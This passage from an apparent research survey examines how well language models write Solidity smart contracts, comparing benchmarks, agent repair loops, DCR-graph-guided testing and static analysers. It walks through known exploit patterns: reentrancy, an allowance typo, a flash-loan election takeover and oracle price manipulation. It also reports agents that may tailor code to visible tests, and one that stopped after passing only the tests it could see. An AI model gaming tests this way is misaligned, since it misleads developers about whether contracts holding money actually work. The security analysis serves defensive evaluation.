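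Extra attempts improved compilation far more than behaviour. GPT-4o's compile rate rose from 68.54 per cent with one attempt to 94.35 per cent with five, while its pass rate rose from 33.39 to 45.16 per cent, so the gap widened from 35 percentage points to 49. A developer who kept asking GPT-4o for new versions until one compiled would usually get one within five attempts, but the chance that it matched the original would still be no better than even.

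*SolEval* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 samples from 28 open-source repositories. For each sample, the model writes one function, given a description, related code from the repository and a similar function as an example. Most of the tests are the projects' own unit tests, and the researchers added more where these did not cover every line and branch.

DeepSeek-V3 had the highest pass rate of the 16 models, but not the highest compile rate once the models had several attempts. With ten attempts, QwQ, a smaller reasoning model, compiled on 76.65 per cent of tasks and passed on 20.26 per cent, while DeepSeek-V3 compiled on 58.61 per cent and passed on 26.29 per cent.

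The SolContractEval and SolEval results are for models from 2024 and early 2025. Current models would probably score higher on both, so the absolute scores are mainly of historical interest. The comparisons within each benchmark are more useful because they show what widens the gap between compiling and behaving correctly.

### Why whole contracts have a larger gap

Ye and colleagues removed one function at a time from each contract, had the model write the missing function given the rest of the original, and tested the result. They also counted the contracts in which every function succeeded when written this way. The table compares these figures with those for writing the whole contract at once.

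| Procedure | Claude 3.7 Sonnet compiles | Claude 3.7 Sonnet passes | GPT-4o compiles | GPT-4o passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function at a time, share of functions | 96.23% | 80.42% | 93.22% | 72.28% |
| One function at a time, share of contracts with every function right | 86.71% | 65.85% | 85.36% | 60.16% |
| All functions at once, share of contracts | 85.48% | 40.65% | 68.54% | 33.39% |

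Claude's pass rate falls by about 40 percentage points from the top row to the bottom. About 15 of those points come from requiring every function in a contract to be correct. The average contract has 11.47 functions, so if each had an independent 80.42 per cent chance of success, only about 8 per cent of contracts would have no failures. In fact 65.85 per cent have none, so failures must cluster in certain contracts.

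The other 25 points come from writing the functions together. Claude's compile rate barely changes at this step, from 86.71 to 85.48 per cent, so almost all the extra failures are in behaviour. Ye and colleagues attribute them to inconsistencies between functions. A contract's functions share state, so they must rely on the same assumptions about what a balance or a flag means, and the compiler can't check that they do.

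Another explanation is possible, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. A model that writes one function at a time is given the developer's code for all the others, which may show conventions that the description leaves out. In one of the paper's failed examples, the function `mintNewDNC` creates new tokens for a user. The original multiplies the requested quantity by 10^(decimals − 1) before adding it to the balance, while the generated version adds the quantity unchanged. If the token had 18 decimals, the amounts would differ by a factor of 10^17.

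Ye and colleagues consider this a misunderstanding, because the description calls the quantity a "raw (unadjusted) amount", which implies that the function should adjust it. But the description doesn't give the factor, and the usual choice would be 10^decimals. An experienced programmer could easily have failed the same test. Some of the 25 points are therefore probably due to gaps in the descriptions, not errors in the model's reasoning. Giving the model the conventions in writing, but not the code of the other functions, would help to separate these causes.

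### State, test strictness and type of contract

The number of functions can't fully explain the difference between the benchmarks. When Claude wrote one function at a time in SolContractEval, almost 16 per cent of all its functions compiled and then failed, compared with 0.34 per cent for GPT-5-mini in SolBench.

GPT-5-mini is the newer model, which may explain some of this, but the selection of functions also matters. Chen, Qin and colleagues filtered out most functions that need existing on-chain state, because differential fuzzing can't test them reliably. Many of the hardest functions to get right, such as those that pay out balances or enforce the phases of a sale, depend on this kind of state. SolBench's high pass rate is therefore good evidence about fairly self-contained functions but weak evidence about the rest.

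The replay test is also stricter in some respects. Of the mismatches Ye and colleagues found, 45.18 per cent were in return values, 43.05 per cent in stored state and 11.86 per cent in events. A wrong event doesn't itself move money, as wrong state can, but it can mislead a website or accounting program that relies on the log. A test that ignored events would show a slightly smaller gap, but the contracts would be no safer.

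SolEval shows that even single functions can be hard to get right. Its models also wrote one function inside an otherwise original project, yet only about 41 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's compiling samples passed. One likely reason is that 1,389 of the 2,217 test cases come from Solady, a library of routines optimised to use very little gas, and such code is often low-level and unusual. The models also had a limit of 512 tokens per answer, which could have cut off longer functions. Extra information made little difference, as DeepSeek-V3's pass rate fell only from 21.72 to 20.17 per cent without the repository context and with a randomly chosen example.

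The type of contract affects compilation and behaviour differently. ERC-20 is the standard for interchangeable tokens, and ERC-721 is the standard for unique ones, such as digital collectibles. In SolContractEval, four of the six models compiled ERC-721 contracts at a clearly higher rate than average, but the category had the worst pass rate. Ye and colleagues attribute the higher compilation rate to the fact that most of these contracts use Solidity 0.8, so the model does not have to handle differences between compiler versions. They attribute the low pass rate to more complicated rules on ownership and approval. The pass rate for ERC-20 contracts was 6.5 points above average, probably because the models had seen many versions of the same simple design.

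In another failed example, the function `depreciateMint` closes a token sale and gives the contract's owner 66 tokens. The original first checks a flag to make sure this happens only once, and the description mentions the flag. The generated version behaves identically on the first call, but it leaves out the check, so the owner can call the function again and receive more tokens.

It is less clear whether Solidity is harder for models than other languages. GPT-3.5 had a Pass@1 of 29.6 per cent on ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes, and 12.1 per cent on SolContractEval. A class resembles a contract in that its functions share data, but the two benchmarks have different tasks and tests, and Ye and colleagues call the comparison only suggestive.

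### Repair with compiler and test feedback

A developer would normally give the model the error messages from its code and ask it to try again. *SolAgent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) automates this process with an agent that writes a contract file, compiles and tests it with Forge, scans it with Slither, and revises it for up to 50 rounds. The agent can also read other files in the project. The researchers evaluated it on SolEval+, which regroups SolEval's functions into 81 complete files with 1,188 tests.

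The paper's headline "Pass@1" of 64.39 per cent is the share of individual tests passed across all files. A contract that passes nine of its ten tests adds nine successes to this total, but would count as a failure under the usual definition. The figure therefore can't be compared with the pass rates above.

| Model | Files that compile, alone → with SolAgent | Tests passed, alone → with SolAgent | Mean share of tests passed per compiling file |
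|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.51% → 95.06% | 25.59% → 64.39% | 77.4% → 78.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32.10% → 90.12% | 14.06% → 56.65% | 68.2% → 76.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.74% → 91.36% | 18.27% → 54.71% | 65.9% → 68.1% |

Most of the increase in tests passed appears to come from more files compiling. With Claude, more than twice as many files compiled as before, but the average compiling file passed almost the same share of its tests. This comparison may understate the agent's effect on behaviour, because the files that compiled only after repair are probably harder.

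When the researchers removed Forge's feedback, Claude's compile rate returned to 39.51 per cent and the share of tests passed to 26.18 per cent. The experiment removed compiler errors and test results together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Removing Slither's feedback left the share of tests passed almost unchanged, at 64.31 per cent, but increased the number of security warnings.

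The same tests guided the repairs and graded the result. The agent could not open the test files, but after each round it received the failed assertions and their locations. It could adjust the code to pass particular tests without getting the general rule right. A second set of tests, hidden from the agent throughout, would show how often this happened. Even with this advantage, the best version failed more than a third of the tests.

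Peng and colleagues tried training instead of feedback, fine-tuning a small Qwen model on SolEval's solutions together with generated code that had passed SolEval's tests. On separate repositories, the model's Compile@5 rose from 66.67 to 100 per cent and its Pass@5 from 16.67 to 58.33 per cent. These gains are large, but all four figures are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that the test set was very small. After training, every task had a solution that compiled, but more than 40 per cent still had none that worked.

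### Results for agents in 2026

More recent benchmarks test agents, which can inspect a project, edit files and run tools before they finish. *ChainBench* (2026), which Circle developed with OpenZeppelin, contains 42 tasks in several smart contract languages. The agent translates a working contract from another language in 31 of them and writes the code from a specification alone in the other 11. It gets credit for a task only if its code passes every test.

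The models performed well on easy and medium tasks, such as adding a list of blocked accounts or transferring ownership, and poorly on hard ones, which typically required a complete contract. This agrees with the SolContractEval results, although these models were about a year newer. The leading models often wrote code that generally worked but lacked an error condition, part of a blocking rule or a guard on initialisation. Some of the code let a transaction through while the contract was supposed to be paused.

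Much of the open-weight models' code failed to build because of type errors, missing modules or wrong function signatures, so it never reached the tests. The code that did build was often close to correct. The compile rate can therefore still separate weak models from strong ones, but it reveals little about the faults that remain in the strong models' code.

Circle also found that results depended on the harness, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. GPT-5.3-Codex did much better in OpenAI's own harness than in a generic one called Terminus-2, where it sometimes stopped after passing only the tests it could see. Telling it to keep working and run more tests helped on some tasks, but it still did worse in Terminus-2. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same in both harnesses Circle tried with it. An agent's pass rate therefore reflects the combination of model and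 harness.

With only 42 tasks, small differences between agents are weak evidence that one is better. If an agent solves half of the tasks, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 15 points either way. The tasks come largely from modified OpenZeppelin contracts and Circle's own products, and most do not involve designing lending or pricing rules, so good results would not show that an agent can write sound economic logic.

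Missing guards also make the choice of tests important. Many general coding benchmarks use only inputs that satisfy a task's preconditions. Lim, Hahn and colleagues point out in *ContractEval* that code can then get a high Pass@k score without enforcing those preconditions.

Repairing real faults appears to be harder still. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built the tasks in *CyberChainBench* from 541 attacks on deployed contracts and asked agents to find, exploit or patch the faults. The best score for patching was 23.4 per cent, compared with 43.7 per cent for exploitation. A patch has to remove a particular weakness from a contract someone else designed, so the patching score doesn't directly measure how well an agent writes new code.

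Comparable evidence for the models of late 2026 comes from general software. Vals AI has models build complete applications in a full development environment, then tests each application by clicking through it as a user would. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 83.52 per cent, but no model consistently produces applications that pass every test.

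## How can tests reach states that no user has reached?

Many faults in a contract appear only after earlier calls have put it into a particular state. A sale has to open before anyone can buy, and a vault has to hold deposits before a faulty withdrawal can drain it. A tester comparing a generated contract with its original therefore has to make the right calls in the right order. In *SolBehave*, Delvecchio and colleagues generate arguments with a fuzzer, take real users' calls from the blockchain's records, and draw on a graph of the contract's intended use for call sequences that may never have occurred.

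### The contracts and the models

The researchers started from 8,360 frequently used Ethereum contracts with published source code, leaving out upgradeable proxies. They deployed each contract on a private test network and replayed its first 200 transactions. They kept the 2,098 contracts that reproduced at least 80 per cent of their history, then narrowed these to the 250 with no more than 20 functions, not counting constructors and functions that only read the state.

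They set the upper limit because models rarely produce a larger contract that compiles. In a separate run, the compile rate averaged 72.4 per cent for contracts with one to five functions, 40.8 per cent for those with 16 to 20, and 5.8 per cent for those with 26 to 30.

For each contract, the researchers replaced the developers' comments with generated descriptions and deleted the function bodies. They kept the signatures and the modifiers, which are reusable guards such as `onlyOwner`. A model then wrote the bodies one at a time and could see the code it had already written. Seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, each did this ten times per contract. If a version failed to compile, the same model got the error message and one attempt to fix it.

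### What fuzzing and replay can reach

*SolBehave* uses Echidna as its differential fuzzer, which tries up to 10,000 calls per function. It reports a difference if one version succeeds and the other reverts, or if both succeed but return different values.

Echidna never combines calls to different functions in this set-up, so it cannot open a closed token sale before trying to buy tokens. Both versions therefore reject every purchase, and the benchmark counts the generated function as equivalent even though the code that issues the tokens has never run.

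Historical replay uses each contract's first 1,000 transactions, so it can open the sale only if the owner opened it in one of those transactions. On average, these transactions call 55.7 per cent of a contract's state-changing functions. Users have little reason to call the rest, which include many setup and emergency functions reserved for the owner.

### Dynamic Condition Response graphs

The third test needs a description of the orders in which a contract's functions may be called. Delvecchio and colleagues use a notation that Hildebrandt and Mukkamala developed for office and hospital work in *Declarative Event-Based Workflow as Distributed Dynamic Condition Response Graphs* (2011). In that paper's example, a doctor must sign a patient's record after prescribing medicine and may not sign an empty record. A flow chart with the steps "prescribe, then sign" enforces both rules, but it also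 forbids harmless variations, such as writing two prescriptions and signing once. A Dynamic Condition Response (DCR) graph states only the rules and permits every order that satisfies them. According to *DisCoveR* (2020), a case-management product used by over 70 per cent of Danish central government institutions includes software that runs these graphs.

The graph consists of events and of arrows between them. An arrow from event A to event B represents one of four relations:

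- **Condition:** B cannot happen until A has happened at least once.
- **Response:** after A happens, B must happen at some later point. Until then, B is pending.
- **Inclusion:** A makes B available.
- **Exclusion:** A makes B unavailable. While B is excluded, it cannot happen, it does not hold up the events that have it as a condition, and nobody is obliged to perform it.

Three sets describe the current situation, which is called the marking: the events that have been executed (Ex), those that are pending (Re, for "response") and those that are included (In). An event e can happen if it belongs to In and if every included event that is a condition for e belongs to Ex. When e happens, the sets change as follows:

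- Ex becomes Ex ∪ {e}.
- In gains the events that e includes and loses those that e excludes.
- Re loses e and gains the events to which e has a response relation.

*Capturing Smart Contract Design with DCR Graphs* (Eshghie, Ahrendt and colleagues, 2023) applied the notation to smart contracts because Solidity has no explicit way to state roles, deadlines or dependencies between actions, so programmers have to build these rules out of ordinary code. *HighGuard* (2023) used such graphs to monitor contracts, turning each `require` into an inclusion or exclusion with a guard. *SolBehave* also attaches guards to relations, so a relation applies only while an expression about the contract's state is true.

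One of the benchmark's contracts, GIFTO, ran a token sale. The owner could open and close the sale, buyers could pay for tokens while it was open, and the owner could withdraw the proceeds. Opening the sale includes the purchase event, and closing the sale excludes it. A purchase has a response relation to the withdrawal, which applies only if the contract's balance is above zero.

| Call | Purchase | Withdrawal of proceeds |
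|---|---|---|
| None yet | Excluded | Not pending |
| Owner opens the sale | Included | Not pending |
| Buyer purchases tokens | Included | Pending |
| Owner closes the sale | Excluded | Pending |
| Owner withdraws the proceeds | Excluded | Not pending |

A condition relation from opening the sale to purchasing would be too weak. A condition stays satisfied once its first event has happened, so the graph would still permit purchases after the owner closed the sale. GIFTO's graph does use a condition for delegated transfers, where another address can transfer some of a holder's tokens only after the holder has given permission.

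Nothing in the contract forces the owner to collect the money. The response relation describes how people are meant to use the contract, and the test generator uses that relation to choose the next call.

### From a graph to a sequence of calls

A language model reads the original source code and writes the graph. It also proposes argument values for each event, such as an amount to transfer. An ordinary algorithm then builds the sequences:

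1. Deploy a fresh copy of the original contract and reset the marking.
2. Read the variables that the guards mention from the deployed contract, and work out which events the graph allows.
3. Choose one of these events. Pending events have priority, followed by events that others are waiting for. The algorithm follows these two preferences with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, so that it still explores. Otherwise it favours events that it has rarely tried or that usually succeed.
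4. Make the call on the original. If it succeeds, keep it and update the marking. If it reverts, discard it.
5. Return to step 2. When no event is possible, start a new sequence from a fresh deployment. Stop after 1,000 successful calls.

The researchers put calls that give up ownership at the end of a sequence, since the original contract would refuse every later owner-only call. They then replay the finished sequences on the generated contracts and report every call that reverts. In GIFTO, a sequence that opens the sale, buys tokens and withdraws the proceeds could expose a generated withdrawal function that fails, even if the real owner never withdrew anything.

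Because every call first runs on the original, an error in the graph cannot make a correct contract look faulty, but it can reduce coverage. One of the paper's authors, who also helped to design DCR graphs, checked the graphs of 30 contracts against the source code. Of the 200 relations the model extracted, 72 per cent were correct, and the model found 88 per cent of the relations it should have. Conditions were the most reliable (96 per cent correct) and inclusions the least (48 per cent). The typical mistakes added relations that the code did not contain, which can block legitimate sequences. No one else repeated the check, but the individual judgements are public.

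The call arguments are a greater weakness than the graph. The model proposes them once, when it extracts the graph, and the algorithm does not look for better ones if a call fails. Of the 256,923 calls attempted, 44,019 failed on the original. The median contract lost only 4.9 per cent of its calls, but 32 contracts lost all of them, which left 218 of the 250 for this test. Even when calls succeed, the test varies their order far more than their amounts.

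The algorithm also makes all its calls from the deployer's address, so it doesn't create situations with competing users, such as a vault where one depositor's donation reduces the next depositor's shares.

### Results for seven models

The compile rate in the table is the average share of a contract's ten versions that compile after repair. The paper calls it Compile@10, but it isn't the chance that at least one of the ten compiles. In the last two columns, a contract counts as different if any of its compiling versions disagrees with the original on any call. The tests of each model's contracts used graphs that the same model had extracted.

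| Model | Compile rate | Functions equivalent under fuzzing | Contracts that differ in historical replay | Contracts that differ in graph-guided replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 92.7% | 33.4% | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 71.3% | 35.5% | 13.6% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 61.8% | 26.6% | 20.8% | 14.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 57.9% | 18.8% | 14.8% | 12.6% |
| Ornith-35B | 52.1% | 16.9% | 21.2% | 16.4% |
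| Codestral-22B | 39.9% | 9.3% | 28.9% | 43.5% |
| Devstral-24B | 26.4% | 2.0% | 31.1% | 34.1% |

Across all models and versions, 31.4 per cent of the function bodies that compiled were equivalent to the originals under fuzzing. The shares for individual models seem to use a different denominator, so they are better for comparing models than for reconstructing this total.

The compile rate predicts the order of the models fairly well. Five of the seven have the same rank for compilation as for equivalence, and the other two, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, swap first and second place. But the compile rate is a poor measure of how much of the code is correct, since even the model whose code compiled over 90 per cent of the time had only a third of its functions judged equivalent.

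### How much does the graph add?

Graph-guided replay found 3 to 17 contracts for each model with differences that historical replay had missed. Testing all seven models with Gemma-4-31B's graphs changed each count by at most two, so the counts depend little on which model reads the source code.

The two kinds of replay call different functions. With Gemma-4-31B's graphs, 311 of the 1,759 functions that change state were called by the generated sequences but not by any replayed user transaction. Most of those 311 were for setup and administration. The user transactions called 511 functions that the sequences missed. These counts are only indirect evidence about new states, because two tests can call the same functions and still leave the contract in different states.

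The graph's benefit over fuzzing is much less clear. All three tests examined 935 cases, counting each model's version of a contract as a separate case. Graph-guided replay flagged 176 of them, and fuzzing flagged all of those too. Historical replay flagged only one case that fuzzing missed. Delvecchio and colleagues attribute the fuzzer's advantage to its higher limit of 10,000 calls for each function, compared with 1,000 for a whole contract.

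This comparison is made contract by contract, however, and a contract can have several faults. The fuzzer may have flagged a contract because of one function while the graph-guided sequence exposed an unrelated fault in another function. This could be common, because fuzzing flagged 78 per cent of all the cases. The published counts show only that the graph adds to historical replay. Matching the individual differences found by each method would show whether the graph also leads to faults that the fuzzer misses.

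The graph-guided test also cannot catch the fault in the paper's opening example, a `withdraw` function without a balance check. To expose it, a test has to request more than the user's balance, but the original rejects that call, so the algorithm discards it at step 4. The fuzzer misses the fault because someone must first call `initialize`.

Delvecchio and colleagues recorded the 44,019 refused calls but did not replay them. They argue that replaying them would count failures caused by the researchers' own unsuitable inputs against the generated contract. This is not entirely convincing, because the two versions agree whenever both refuse a call, whatever the reason. They disagree only if the generated contract accepts a call that the original refused, which is the effect of a missing guard. The researchers do plan to run a test that replays refused calls.

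Missing owner checks present a similar problem. The paper states that the benchmark detects access-control faults reliably, but in two of the three tests the caller is always the owner. The fuzzer calls both versions through a small test contract that deploys and therefore owns them, and the graph-guided calls come from the deployer's address. Both tests can detect a function that wrongly rejects the owner. If a model leaves an owner check out of a function body, neither test is likely to detect the omission, because both call the function only as the owner.

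### What matters to a user and to an attacker

Gemma-4-31B's contracts agreed with the originals on 99.6 per cent of the historical calls and 98.4 per cent of the graph-guided ones, yet the fuzzer found a difference in two-thirds of the model's functions. Both results can be true because the replay figures are averages over calls, and users may make most of their calls to a few popular functions. The fuzzer's figure is the share of functions that failed, and a function fails if even one of thousands of inputs gives a different result.

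For example, suppose the original `transfer` rejects an amount of zero and the generated one accepts it. If no user has ever sent zero tokens, the two versions behave the same on every historical call, but the fuzzer will probably try zero and report the difference.

Someone who wants to make ordinary payments learns more from historical replay, since it uses the kinds of calls people make. But the test compares only whether each call succeeds or reverts. If a generated `transfer` credits the recipient with twice the right amount, the call succeeds in both versions, so the test misses the error.

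The researchers also recorded the gas used, the type and indexed values of each event, and the results of read-only functions that take no arguments, and found no further differences. But these records could easily miss the double credit, because the standard token event does not index the amount transferred and the function that reads a user's balance takes an address as an argument. The replay test of Ye and colleagues is stricter in this respect because it also compares key state variables.

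An attacker chooses the inputs, so a high average offers little protection. In *Enforcing Control Flow Integrity on DeFi Smart Contracts*, Chen, Minwalla and colleagues (2025) examined attacks on 37 decentralised finance (DeFi) protocols, which are systems of contracts for lending, trading and similar services. In 32 cases, the attack called functions in a pattern that had never appeared in the protocol's earlier transactions. Four of the other five used familiar functions but called back into the contract in unusual ways. The sample overstates how often attacks look new, because the researchers excluded attacks that needed only a single ordinary call. It still shows why replaying past transactions can miss the sequence an attacker will use.

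Fuzzing is closer to what an attacker does, but its failure rate doesn't measure how often faults are exploitable. Many of its inputs are implausible, and a different output for a meaningless input may be harmless. Fuzzing can also miss serious attacks. Many attacks on the 37 protocols combined several functions in one transaction, which a fuzzer that repeats a single function cannot reproduce. Graph-guided replay combines functions, but it sends each call as a separate transaction and sends only calls that the original accepts.

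### The original program as the test oracle

All three tests take the original contract as the standard. Mughal and Bilal (2026) review 83 studies in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* and classify test oracles by what could justify a verdict, such as a written requirement, another program or a model's general knowledge. They note that a test oracle taken from existing code can catch later changes but not a bug that is already there. In *SolBehave*, a generated contract that copies a fault from the original therefore passes, while one that corrects the fault counts as different. The 80 per cent requirement for including a contract ensures only that the original repeats its past behaviour, which may be wrong.

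The graph is not an independent standard either, because the model extracts it from the same source code. If the original developers forgot a guard, the graph will probably lack it too. Tests that language models write from existing code have a similar problem. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which such tests detected 25 per cent of faults, but only about 14 per cent when the model wrote them from faulty code.

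Delvecchio and colleagues argue that the differences they found are real defects, because models whose code compiles less often also produce code that differs more from the originals. This pattern makes random noise an unlikely explanation, but harmless differences could follow the same pattern, since weaker models may also introduce more of them.

Research on general software gives some idea of how often a difference in behavior is a fault. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 patches that three coding tools had written for problems in Python projects and that had passed the benchmark's tests. They had a language model write further tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' own, and found that 260 patches behaved differently. They inspected 77 of these by hand, judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not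 decide about the other 51.

The high number of undecided cases is not surprising. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that a test may use an input for which nobody has defined the right result, or may detect something that the developers' patch does by accident. One of the 77 cases concerns code that prints a tuple, Python's fixed list of values. A tuple with one value needs a trailing comma, as in `(1,)`. The developers' patch adds the comma to every tuple, so it prints an empty one as `(,)`, which is not valid Python. The generated patch adds the comma only where it is needed. A test that treats the developers' version as correct would mark the generated patch's valid output as a fault.

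The proportions may differ for smart contracts, where an unclear result can involve money. But they suggest that someone who knows the contract's purpose should inspect a sample of the differences before anyone treats the equivalence rate as the rate of correct code. *SolBehave* reports manual validation of the graphs but no similar check of the differences.

Testers can also compare the generated code with several independent programs. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) removes a test if the programs accepted as correct solutions give different results for it. This avoids relying on one program's quirks, although the paper warns that accepted programs may share a hidden defect. The method could work for standard tokens, which many teams have implemented separately. A contract with an unusual design may have only one implementation, in which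 case the tester needs a written specification.

### Which contracts and models the results cover

Most contracts in the benchmark are tokens or resemble them. The benchmark contains few lending systems, bridges (which move assets between blockchains) or voting systems, where faults that depend on the order of calls probably matter most. The replay tests also start from a newly deployed contract, so they can miss faults that appear only after years of use.

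*SolBehave* also cannot specify delays in its graphs, because it uses the basic version of DCR graphs, which lacks deadlines. Eshghie and colleagues use an extended version with deadlines to express a loan rule that lets the bank charge a fine after a month unless the client has repaid the loan.

All seven models ran on a single graphics card, compressed to about 4 bits per parameter. Compression can make a model less accurate, and the benchmark includes none of the leading closed models, so the percentages are not estimates for the best systems of late 2026. The contracts, graphs and test scripts are public, so other researchers can run the same tests on stronger models.

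## Which faults do static analysers miss?

Someone who asks a model for a new contract usually has no original to compare it with, but static analysers need only the source code or the compiled program. The fastest take about a second. They are good at finding faults that look much the same in every contract, but most of the faults behind large thefts look like ordinary code unless the reader knows what the contract is for or how other contracts can influence it.

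### How Slither finds a reentrancy fault

The following function pays out a user's whole balance in ether:

```solidity
function withdrawAll() external {
    uint256 amount = balances[msg.sender];
    (bool ok, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
    require(ok);
    balances[msg.sender] = 0;
}
```

If the user is itself a contract, receiving ether runs some of its code. Suppose the vault holds 100 ether, of which 10 belong to an attacker's contract. When the first payment arrives, that contract calls `withdrawAll` again. The last line, which sets the balance to zero, has not run yet, so the recorded balance is still 10 and the vault pays another 10. Ten nested payments empty the vault before any of the calls reaches that line. This fault is called reentrancy, and the usual remedy is to set the balance to zero before sending the ether.

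Feist, Grieco and Groce (2019), in *Slither*, explain how their analyser detects it:

1. The Solidity compiler turns the source code into a syntax tree, which Slither takes as its input.
2. Slither works out which statements can follow which, and stores the result as a control-flow graph.
3. It translates the code into SlithIR, a simpler language with fewer than 40 instructions. One version of this translation gives a variable a new name each time its value changes, which makes it easy to trace where a value came from.
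4. It lists the state variables that each function reads and writes, and marks the values that a caller can influence.
5. Detectors search this information for known patterns.

The reentrancy detector finds that `withdrawAll` reads `balances`, calls an outside address, and then writes to `balances`. It can raise a warning from this order alone, without any information about what a vault is.

Feist and colleagues ran the reentrancy detectors of four tools on the 1,000 most used contracts with published source code. Slither took 0.79 seconds per contract on average and flagged 112 contracts. In the sample of findings they checked by hand, 10.9 per cent of Slither's were false alarms, compared with 25 to 91 per cent for the other tools. Many of the false alarms were in code that was reentrant but harmless, for example because only the owner could exploit it. The comparison covers only reentrancy,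 and Slither's developers carried it out.

Slither had 93 detectors by October 2024, according to *Leveraging Slither and Interval Analysis to build a Static Analysis Tool* (2024). Some depend on rules of thumb. For instance, to find functions that lack an owner check, Slither looks for ones that never compare the caller's address with anything. It would therefore miss a function that only checks that the caller is not the zero address, although anyone could call it.

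### How Mythril searches for a harmful input

Mythril uses symbolic execution, working through the compiled program with symbols in place of actual inputs. At each branch, it records the condition for taking each path it follows. It then passes the conditions to a constraint solver, which looks for values that satisfy all of them.

If the `withdraw` function has no balance check, the subtraction goes wrong when the requested amount a is greater than the user's balance b. Nothing in the code rules this out, so the solver might return b = 100 and a = 150, which is a working attack. With the check in place, the path to the subtraction also requires b ≥ a. This contradicts a > b, so the solver reports that no such input exists.

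Symbolic execution is more informative than pattern matching, but much slower. Twenty independent yes-or-no branches produce over a million paths, and loops and repeated calls multiply them further. Vella, Cinà and colleagues, in *Vulnerability Assessment of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts in Ethereum* (2025), limited Mythril to 20 minutes per contract and still needed about 80 hours for 250 contracts. A search that stops at a time limit leaves some paths unexplored.

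The solver also needs a condition that defines the fault. A condition such as "the result is below zero" works for any contract, but "this depositor received too many shares" makes sense only for a particular pricing rule, which someone would have to write down.

### Faults that depend on what the contract is for

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* (2023), describe a token contract with a single wrong word in a formula. Token holders can give other people an allowance to spend some of their tokens. When a spender transfers tokens, the contract checks the allowance and then reduces it. In simplified form, the faulty code was:

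```solidity
require(allowance[from][msg.sender] >= amount);
allowance[from][msg.sender] = allowance[from][to] - amount;
```

The second line should read the caller's allowance, but it reads the recipient's. Suppose Alice has given Bob an allowance of 10 tokens. Eve, who has no allowance, asks to transfer 0 tokens from Alice to Bob. The guard passes because 0 ≥ 0, and the next line sets Eve's allowance to 10 − 0. She can now take 10 of Alice's tokens. The code has a guard, its types are valid and nothing overflows. A reader has to understand what an allowance is to recognise the fault. Several rounds of auditing, including automatic analysis, missed it before an ethical hacker reported it.

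Wrong units are hard to detect for the same reason. Without `* 1 ether`, the cupcake machine compares two whole numbers, and there is no general rule about which whole numbers a programmer may compare.

Rounding differs slightly, because Zhang and colleagues list loss of precision among the faults that existing tools cover. A tool can report that a division drops a remainder, but someone has to decide who should bear the loss. Suppose a vault holds 1,000 units against 100 shares, and a user withdraws 9 units, worth 0.9 shares. If the vault rounds up, the user gives up 1 share. If it rounds down, the user gives up nothing and takes 9 units from the other holders. Rounding down is the safe choice for deposits, so a detector cannot forbid one direction in every case.

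Static analysers have even less to detect when a program omits something it is required to do. Suppose an escrow contract is supposed to hold a buyer's payment until the seller delivers, and refund the buyer after a deadline. If a model leaves out the refund function, every remaining line can be correct. Some analysers warn about ether that can never leave a contract, but they would not do so here because the seller can still collect it.

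### Faults that depend on other calls and contracts

Another contract in the study by Zhang and colleagues lets token holders elect a new owner. Holders have two days to vote by sending tokens to the contract. After that, anyone can call `end`, which appoints the candidate if the contract holds more than half of all tokens. The delay should stop people from voting with a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction.

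However, anyone can send tokens to the contract directly with the token's own transfer function, which has no deadline. An attacker can stand for election, wait until voting has closed, and then, in one transaction, borrow a majority of the tokens, transfer them to the contract, call `end`, withdraw the contract's funds and repay the loan. Each function enforces the guards its programmer wrote, so an analyser could find this sequence only if someone had specified that tokens sent outside `vote` do not count.

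Price manipulation also involves a second contract. Zhang and colleagues give a simplified lending contract whose users deposit ether and borrow dollar tokens. If a loan exceeds 80 per cent of the collateral's value, anyone may repay it and take the collateral. The lender's price oracle is an exchange that holds a pool of both assets. The lender computes the price of ether by dividing the dollar tokens in the pool by the ether. The exchange accepts any trade that keeps the product of the two amounts constant.

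| | Ether in the pool | Dollars in the pool | Price of 1 ether | 80% of the value of 100 ether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 100 | 400,000 | 4,000 | 320,000 |
| After the attacker sells 100 ether | 200 | 200,000 | 1,000 | 80,000 |

A borrower owes 100,000 dollars against 100 ether of collateral. The loan is safe at the normal price of ether but not at the price after the attacker's trade. The attacker repays the debt, receives ether worth 400,000 dollars at the normal price, and then reverses the trade. The profit is 300,000 dollars before fees, and a flash loan can supply the starting capital.

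The lender's division is arithmetically correct, but its safety depends on whether someone can move the pool's balances within a single transaction, which the lender's code doesn't show. Using an average price over a longer period prevents this attack, because a price that lasts for only one transaction has no weight in the average. A pattern detector can still help by listing every place where a contract reads a price from an exchange. Zhang and colleagues built such a detector, but they used it to guide their own audits because a person has to decide which readings are dangerous.

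### Measurements from 2023 and 2024

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often automatic tools cannot detect exploitable faults. They collected 341 faults from Code4rena, a platform where auditors compete to find faults in projects before launch, and 44 from deployed contracts. Attackers had exploited 28 of those 44, and ethical hackers had reported the other 16 for a reward. All dated from 2021 and 2022.

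The researchers then reviewed 37 tools and counted a fault as detectable if at least one tool covered its type. Even if every tool worked perfectly within its scope, 271 of the 341 contest faults and 35 of the 44 others would be undetectable, or 79.5 per cent of each group. As a check, they ran Slither and an older tool, Oyente, on the data, and neither found any of the faults classified as undetectable.

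| Type of undetectable fault | Audit contests | Deployed contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of a price oracle | 16 | 12 |
| Wrong accounting formula | 72 | 3 |
| Two users or assets with the same identifier | 43 | 1 |
| One of several linked variables not updated | 49 | 4 |
| Unexpected route to a privileged operation | 25 | 8 |
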